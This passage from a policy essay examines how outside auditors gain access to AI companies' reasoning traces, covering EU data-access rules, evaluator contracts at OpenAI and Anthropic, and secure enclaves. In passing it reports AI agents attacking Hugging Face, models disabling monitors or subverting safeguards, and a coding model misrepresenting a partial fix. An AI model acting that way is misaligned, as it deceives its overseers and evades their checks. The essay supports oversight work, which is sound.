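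The platform may ask for an amendment only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. In either case it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose, so it can't simply refuse access by citing trade secrets.

The regulator also decides how researchers get access. The platform may send less sensitive data as files, but the regulator can require a secure environment for sensitive records. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold so that researchers know what to ask for. AI auditors have no equivalent overview. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, began with a set of transcripts that turned out to be far too small.

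The same procedure could work for stored traces. An auditor might ask to read every trace in which a model disabled a monitor. The company could object that the traces reveal its training methods, and propose running the auditor's program over the archive and returning counts (tier 2). The regulator would then have to decide whether counts are enough to answer the auditor's question. If the auditor wants to know why the model disabled the monitor, counts aren't enough, and the regulator should order access in a secure room instead.

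The system opened on 29 October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. An application filed on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and a dispute over amendments could have added another month. Few studies could have gone from application to publication since the system opened. Early enforcement concerned a separate part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible platform data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Platforms that resist sharing public posts are unlikely to share internal records willingly.

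Five months is too slow for an audit before release, for which evaluators often get a week or two. The regulator could avoid much of this delay by vetting auditors in advance, so that it only has to settle the scope of each audit. The AI Act's rules allow this, since the Commission may keep a standing list of experts and appoint from it without a new selection. The Article 40 timetable would be tolerable for audits of what a model did over the past six months, which are less urgent.

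### Whose secrets the data holder protects

A census bureau can decide for itself who gets access to its data, and few people object because the bureau isn't the subject of the research. The confidential data also belongs to the households and firms that supplied it, and the bureau can't waive its legal duty to protect it for convenience.

Most of an AI company's secrets are its own, and it can disclose them if it likes, as Anthropic did when it gave every developer the full traces of Claude Sonnet 3.7. A company that tells an auditor its traces are confidential is therefore stating a preference, perhaps a well-founded one, and someone other than the company should weigh it against the public's interest in the audit. The company's objections deserve more deference when traces contain customers' details, because that information belongs to other people.

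The Commission's rules for enforcement cases suggest a way to test claims of secrecy. The Commission can ask a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This puts the work on the company, which knows what is secret, and discourages it from marking everything confidential.

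### Sanctions for auditors who leak and companies that obstruct

Outsiders who leak census data can go to prison. A company can't make leaking a crime by contract, although deliberate theft of trade secrets is already a crime in the United States. That law is of little use against carelessness, which is how most of the UK Biobank data on GitHub got there. Suing for damages wouldn't help much either, because a small nonprofit could never pay what a frontier company might claim to have lost.

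Losing access would probably be a stronger deterrent. An auditor whose work depends on reading traces would suffer badly if one serious leak barred them from every company, and barring their employer too would give colleagues a reason to be careful. The EU already has milder versions of this penalty, since the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information and a regulator can end a platform researcher's access under Article 40.

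The company shouldn't decide whether a leak has occurred, since it could then remove an auditor who criticizes it by accusing them of one. Telling a regulator about a danger shouldn't count as a leak. According to Yicai, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report possible breaches. An auditor's contract should state that they may use it.

Penalties for obstructing an audit vary widely by jurisdiction. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that does so up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and early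 evidence of a breach.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York's law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums would be small for a frontier company. Neither law requires a company to show traces, so neither punishes a refusal to do so. An American auditor who is refused access can withhold a favourable conclusion and report the refusal publicly, if the contract with the company allows it.

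## Approving auditors and agreeing their terms

No American law gives auditors a right to read a model's reasoning traces, so auditors in the United States have only the rights that a company grants by contract. The terms of that contract affect how far the audit can be trusted. A company that picks the auditor's staff and approves the final report can influence the result without altering the traces. Until 2026, most such contracts covered a few days or weeks of testing before a model's release. Companies have since begun to allow embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the company on its systems for weeks or months.

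### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI describes a cooperative arrangement in which assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement and get early access to a model. Before they publish, OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several organisations received raw reasoning traces this way as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.

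The contract language gives OpenAI more control than this description suggests. It defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs (and therefore their traces), and anything the assessor created using them. Assessors may publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an assessor bound by this wording would need permission to tell readers about these restrictions.

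Suppose an auditor tests an early version of the coding model from the leap-year example and finds the trace in which the model decides to pass off its patch as a general fix. A month later, the company releases a slightly different version. The excerpts treat every version and snapshot of a model separately, so the tested version still counts as unreleased and its traces stay confidential. The auditor could repeat the test on the public version, but that version may behave differently, and customers can't see its raw traces.

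In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A company that hides its models' reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation would probably claim that the traces are trade secrets.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions or the tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI seems to have kept to the understanding,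 but if it hadn't, METR might have needed OpenAI's approval to say so.

### New promises in September 2026

Companies came under pressure to offer better terms after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for such evaluators "a great idea". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, which promises an outside auditor.

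AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make this kind of work credible. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms they work under. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Companies should also admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff, because readers can't tell a settled judgement from one team's opinion when there is only one evaluator.

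OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether OpenAI's teams followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception.

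The principles also give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, because early publication would help attackers. But a company could use the time to fix only the reported example and then claim the wider problem is solved. A contract should therefore set a maximum delay and let the assessor test the fix.

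### Four assessments inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which analyses the calculations inside models. Some of the details below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

| Assessor | Length and team | What it examines | Evidence it can use |
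|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Raw traces from a handful of models, and many transcripts from past training and tests |
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training records, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged |
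| METR | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the quality of its monitoring | Records of the model's attempts during training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers | Faults and misalignment that arise during training | Mainly the model's internal calculations |

The pilots give assessors much more time than they had before. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, and could see the reasoning traces on only two of those days. Six people working for four months have roughly 3,800 hours, enough to read about 46,000 traces without AI help at five minutes each. Apollo's staff are unlikely to spend the time that way, but with this much time, their conclusions depend more on what OpenAI lets them see than on how fast they can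 read.

METR has unusual freedom within its part of the programme. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities and can follow up one search with another. The Hugging Face investigators could follow up their first findings only because OpenAI invited them back.

Goodfire's project is harder to count as an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The project could well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check on the company's claims.

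### Staff approval, conflicts of interest and payment

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. The Census Bureau also vets outsiders before it grants them sworn status, but an AI company might be tempted to reject a prominent critic and cite confidentiality. This would be harder if the company had to justify each rejection in writing and the auditor could publish the number of rejections.

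Outsiders have the opposite worry, that an auditor is too close to the company. The protocols OpenAI announced in November include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between auditor and company. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they evaluate.

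Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, whose charity funds the organisation, has been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

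Better disclosure rules could catch most of this. An auditor could ask staff about job offers and relatives' shares, and ask donors about their investments. But Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and disclosure does little about that. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to allow for the second. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, but guaranteeing both rounds by contract in advance would remove the temptation.

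An auditor's past work can cause a milder conflict of interest. Apollo Research has previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their safeguards. Few organisations know the subject as well. Still, if Apollo's judgement relied heavily on that earlier work, readers would want another group to check that judgement.

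In 2025 OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and said this never depended on results. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

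Free tokens can be worth a lot of money. The six-day Hugging Face investigation involved roughly $400,000 of credits. An auditor that uses free tokens only for the audit gains little from them. But METR, which is funded by donations, also uses company tokens for its own research and engineering, so a company could make METR's other projects more expensive by withdrawing them. A payment clause should therefore cover credits as well as cash, and the auditor should publish the credits' approximate value.

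### Scope and the right to widen it

Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is weaker than a right to whatever access the investigation requires, but readers can at least see where the auditor had to stop. A company might also hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if it knows the refusal will be published.

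Apollo's pilot has already led to a dispute over scope. OpenAI's announcement listed four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had read the task so narrowly that it took in only "one part of one model's training".

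If Meinke is right, Apollo can probably say something about the first claim but little about the third. A model's behaviour during one part of its training doesn't show what it or other models did when OpenAI's staff used them for daily work. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, told EconoTimes that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

EconoTimes's account leaves it unclear whether OpenAI withdrew access it had promised or the two sides had understood the scope differently. OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages and described the records for only the first in detail, so the narrow scope might apply to that stage alone. Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Either way, a list of claims was evidently not enough to prevent the argument, so a contract should also name the models, dates and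 types of records the auditor may use to test each claim.

### Disputes and publication

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also raise concerns with the committee directly. This process is better than leaving the decision to the staff whose work is under review, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance. The outside mediator that Brundage and colleagues proposed would be more independent.

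Appeals also need to be decided quickly. If one takes two weeks, Transluce will spend a third of its pilot waiting for an answer. A contract for such a short assessment should require a decision within a few days and give the auditor back any time lost to a late one.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, and at least one of the models it will test is internal-only. This keeps competitors from learning about a model that OpenAI hasn't announced, but such a model may be the most capable one OpenAI's staff use. Unless OpenAI releases the model or lifts the restriction, the public will not learn what Transluce finds in the model's traces.

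The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't use redactions to hide a problem from it. Readers outside the company still have to trust the committee to act on the findings.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, under which an assessor could not freely describe even the terms of its agreement.

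### Contact with employees

An auditor can read every trace in one folder without learning that a second folder exists. An employee might mention the second folder in informal conversation, but OpenAI's pilots limit such conversation, which critics consider one of the pilots' main weaknesses.

Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR, if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

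The confirmation rule has some merit, because an engineer may misremember how a monitor works, and an auditor who quoted the engineer could publish an error as if it were the company's position. But the rule also lets OpenAI delay confirming, or refuse to confirm, an embarrassing fact that Apollo can't prove from records. The pre-approval rule is harder to defend, since the people a company didn't think to approve may be the ones who know about a problem it overlooked. In the Hugging Face investigation, a researcher's remark about how OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate pointed to a possible cause outside the agreed questions.

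Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show assessors what staff say to one another when they aren't preparing answers for an auditor. Von Arx and other safety researchers said the pilots fell far short of the access Altman had promised in September. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

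OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. Both accounts can be true, because Transluce will see raw traces that no customer can see, but an OpenAI employee doing similar work could message a colleague without asking permission.

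### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". The table gives the main differences from OpenAI's pilots. It relies partly on a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), and on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

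| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval |
| Equipment and tools | Company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | On-site equipment, with models and records selected for each assessment |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo can speak freely only with approved staff |
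| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

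Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's team similarly uses the company's offices and can talk to staff every day. But a bank can't remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decide not to renew the arrangement.

The terms for a particular report may also differ from those the company announced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, describes a right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the redaction categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, and Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended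 on them. Readers should therefore check the report itself for its terms, even if the company has published a general policy.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An auditor's right to talk to employees does little good if employees fear losing their jobs for talking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

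The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers reject this account. In a joint letter, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". According to the Associated Press, Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni, who had worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, reported losing OpenAI's trust for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's case seems different. Wang described accidentally opening an executive's email that an IT error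 had left accessible, and reporting it within minutes.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) sides with the researchers. Koch and two co-authors, who include supporters of AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They also write that OpenAI repeated its accusation without further evidence. But an employee with permission to speak to an auditor can still disclose an unrelated secret. The public hasn't seen the messages, so it can't judge whether the researchers revealed something the evaluators had no right to know.

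Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to say less to auditors. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An approved list of contacts could help, because an employee on it would know that a conversation was authorised. The company would have to state on the list which subjects the permission covers, and promise not to punish anyone for answering an auditor's questions in good faith. Employees who aren't on the list need protection too, or auditors will hear only from people the company has chosen.

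### A checklist for access agreements

The checklist below combines the terms of the 2026 arrangements with the Forum's open letter and AEF-1, and adds clauses to close the gaps described above. Each missing clause makes some kinds of conclusion less trustworthy, but an audit without it isn't necessarily wrong. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was informative even though OpenAI had the right to block it, partly because METR told readers about that right.

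| Clause | What the agreement should settle | What to distrust if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approval | The company may reject people only on listed grounds and must give written reasons | The claim that the auditor chose its own team |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff disclose past jobs, job offers and relatives' stakes; the organisation discloses its owners and its donors' stakes | Favourable judgements that rest on opinion more than on published evidence |
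| Payment | No payment depends on findings, and the auditor publishes the value of any free credits | Any description of the auditor as unpaid or independent |
| Scope | The claims under test, with the models, dates and records available for each | Statements that the auditor "found no evidence" of a problem |
| Wider access | The auditor can request more and publish every refusal | The suggestion that the auditor followed the evidence wherever it led |
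| Contact with employees | Auditors can approach any relevant employee, and the company won't punish honest answers | Descriptions of how safeguards work in daily practice |
| Disputes | Someone outside management decides by a fixed date | Gaps that the report attributes to lack of time |
| Publication | The company can remove listed kinds of secrets but can't block conclusions, and any delay has a limit | The absence of bad news |
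| Internal-only models | The auditor can publish at least its conclusions about them | Assurances about the most capable systems the company uses |
| Disclosure of terms | The auditor may publish all the conditions above | Any assumption that the missing terms were good ones |

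## Building the place where traces are read

Once a company and an auditor have agreed terms, the auditor needs somewhere to study the traces. The choice of place affects who could steal the text, which tools the auditor can use and whether the company can watch the auditor's searches. The traces may be fake or incomplete even if the place is secure, so the auditor also needs ways to test them.

### Two meanings of "enclave"

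The word "enclave" has two meanings in writing about secure access. Statisticians sometimes use it for a secure research environment, such as one of the Census Bureau's rooms. Computer engineers use it for a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor where code runs on data that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read.

An auditor in a secure research environment can open a strange trace and keep reading until it makes sense. A hardware enclave normally runs a program on the data and returns a result without anyone reading the data. This is much like OpenSAFELY, except that the chip enforces the rules. If a company offers "enclave access" to its traces, the contract should state whether people will read them or only programs.

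### Four settings compared

| Setting | Security | Main cost | Freedom for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company devices on site | No copy leaves the company, and its staff can supervise | Travel, desks and staff time | High if the company allows it, but the company can record every search |
| Remote desktop | Traces stay on the company's servers, but a user could photograph the screen or lend someone a login | Setting up and supporting the system | Can work for months and return to a question, with whatever tools the company installs |
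| Neutral host's environment | The company can't watch the work, but a second organisation holds the traces | Building and guarding another secure site | High, and can compare several companies |
| Hardware enclave | People see only what the agreed program releases | Engineering and code review | Low, because each new question needs an approved program |

The Hugging Face investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and METR's team at Anthropic uses company laptops. Working on site is quick to arrange because nobody has to move the traces, and if the contract permits it, an auditor can ask a nearby engineer what an odd log entry means. But the company owns the machines, so an auditor's searches may reveal what they suspect. If an auditor searches for traces that mention a security scanner, for example, the company could prepare an explanation or, in the worst case, edit traces the auditor hasn't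 reached.

With a remote desktop, the auditor can follow up a finding without asking for another visit. But the company can't easily see who is at the keyboard, and unregistered people got into UK Biobank's platform with borrowed logins. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list compromised credentials and lingering access among seven security risks from outside evaluation. Their RUSI paper, which Google supported, recommends time limits on access, among other principles. A company could give each auditor a physical security key and a login that expires, but neither would stop someone from photographing the screen.

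A neutral host keeps the company from watching the auditor's searches, but both sides have to trust it. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on testing models with private questions, explains that the parties rely on such a host to keep the model secret and the questions out of its training. A host for traces could hold archives from several companies, but those archives would attract thieves and need continuous work to secure. On 1 October 2026, for example, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

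Auditors also need their tools wherever they work. AISI's Transect, for example, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. It is open source, so a company's staff can inspect it before installing it. Automated readers raise a conflict of interest, because the most capable model available on the company's premises is probably the company's own. The Hugging Face investigators relied mostly on a model that had taken part in the attack. An open-weight model from another developer would avoid this conflict and could run in any of the four settings.

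An auditor could search stored traces with a program in a hardware enclave, without the company learning exactly what the program was looking for, and then read the flagged traces on site. If the auditor has reason to think the company would interfere, a neutral host is worth the extra cost. An enclave is a poor place to start an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor doesn't yet know what to search for.

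### How a hardware enclave works

Suppose an auditor wants to count how often a coding model plans to pass off a partial fix as a complete one. The company has 37,500 stored traces. The auditor has a program built around an open-weight language model, and some secret examples of what it should flag. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a model with secret questions, which the steps below follow.

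1. Both sides agree on the program. They review its code, including the rule for what it may return, such as one count and the reference numbers of up to 20 traces. They also agree on the operating system and the other software beneath it.
2. The hardware records what it loads. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed statement is the attestation.
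3. Each side checks the attestation. It tests the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software. It also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The company encrypts the traces so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in. The auditor sends the secret examples in the same way.
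5. The program runs. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so an operator who copied the memory would get gibberish.
6. The agreed result leaves the enclave, which then shuts down and destroys the key.

The third step works only if both sides know which software a hash stands for. Developers can publish the source code and ensure that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. An auditor can then compile it and compare the hashes, or ask someone they trust to do so. If the machine is running different software, one honest person can expose this by publishing the mismatch.

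Each side may want to hide part of its code from the other. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. An auditor could use this to conceal what a program looks for. Someone still has to check the permitted result before it leaves, because a program could spell out a sentence from a trace in what look like reference numbers.

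### What each side still has to trust

| | No longer has to trust | Still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The auditor's staff not to copy traces during the search; the computer's operator not to read them | The chip maker, the agreed code and the security of the building |
| Auditor | The company to run the agreed program, pass on the true result and leave the secret examples alone | The chip maker, the code and the building, and also the company to supply genuine and complete traces |

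Attacks published in 2025 suggest that someone with physical access to a computer can defeat its secure enclave without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues say that defeating a well-built enclave would require the computer's operator and the chip's maker to collude. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail, which takes about three minutes and uses cheap hardware attached to the computer's memory. The attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system. The attack works on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's attestation for its AI chips relies on those enclaves, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that they could break it too. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks that require physical access.

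How secure an enclave is therefore depends partly on whose building it is in. A company that hosts the enclave already has the traces, but it could steal the auditor's secret examples, or forge an attestation and run a different program that finds nothing. If the auditor hosts the enclave, the auditor could steal the company's traces. A guarded site that neither side controls would reduce both risks, so using an enclave doesn't entirely remove the need for a neutral host.

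Running the same audit on different makers' chips solves only part of the problem. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) points out that it lets the parties choose later which attestation to believe. But each extra machine also holds the confidential data, so one broken enclave is enough to leak the data.

### Designs and trials so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a small and very old model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of biology questions replaced AISI's confidential tests. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the program took only 71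 seconds of this, so people spent most of the time reviewing and approving things.

OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed the "central milestone", because neither side had brought anything confidential. A second trial, in 2026, did use confidential material. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI used questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to the announcement, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions.

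The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that the evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. The model relied on Google's proprietary code, and rewriting it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the builds of the operating system. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. But if an evaluator suspected a company of cheating, an attestation that depended on that company would do little to resolve the suspicion.

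Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed an enclave for deeper audits. The auditor could record a model's internal calculations or alter them to see what changed, while controls limited and monitored the data that left. The public account of the trial comes from Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting and so has an interest in a good result. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave slowed it by about 7% in normal use and by about 33% when the auditor's tool was recording its internal calculations.

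Most of the extra delay came from the link between the main processor and the AI chips, which the enclave has to encrypt. The processor normally sends one instruction per token across that link, but the recording tool made it send hundreds. An automated trace reader works on text and doesn't need that tool, so its overhead should be closer to 7%.

Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype whose enclave attests to the hashes of the model, the test program, the test data and the result, and publishes this attestation in a log that anyone can check. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and handled only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. At those speeds, a single machine would take nearly 13 years to process 37,500 traces of 20,000 tokens each on ordinary processors, compared with about six weeks on a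 GPU. Models read faster than they write, so a real search would take less time, but an auditor would still need enclaves with GPUs.

| Trial | What it kept confidential | Scale | Time or overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | Nothing; public stand-ins for a model and test set | GPT-2 and five rows of data | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer and run |
| Cambridge prototype, 2025 | Model weights and test data, with public ones as stand-ins | A compressed model with 8 billion parameters; 500 questions per test | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU |
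| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | Weights and internal calculations | About 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs | About 7%, or 33% with the recording tool |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Google's weights and unpublished questions | One small commercial model on one GPU | Under 5%, a figure cited from Nvidia |

None of these trials protected an archive of reasoning traces. Traces should be easier to handle than the secrets in the trials in one respect, because the company's model weights and proprietary code don't have to enter the enclave. Only the traces and the auditor's reading program have to go in, and both sides can inspect the program in advance.

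*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) handles traces without relying on an enclave. The system cuts each trace into segments and gives each auditor only some of them, so no single auditor can reconstruct the whole. The auditors may be people, language models or simple programs. Each submits a hash of their vote first and reveals the vote later, which stops them from copying one another. In tests on open models, the system found flaws in the reasoning. The design tolerates up to 30% dishonest auditors.

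Splitting traces between auditors works well for checking whether each step of a calculation is correct, but much less well for finding deception. If one auditor received the line in the leap-year trace about the test checking only one date, and another received the decision to describe the patch as leap-year handling, both might miss the problem because the evidence is in the combination of the two.

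*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, helps explain why so little of this is in regular use. It proposes an enclave with a standard interface for examining a model's internal calculations, a controlled exit for results and three possible layouts that distribute trust differently. It describes the hardware as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place. A sensible next trial for traces would be small, using one month of one company's stored traces to answer one question, such as how often a model tried to get around a monitor.

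### Fixing the archive before the audit

Even if a secure room or an enclave works perfectly, the auditor may be studying traces that someone has doctored. The problem is smaller when auditors send their own prompts, because they know how many traces they should get back, whereas only the company knows how many stored traces there were.

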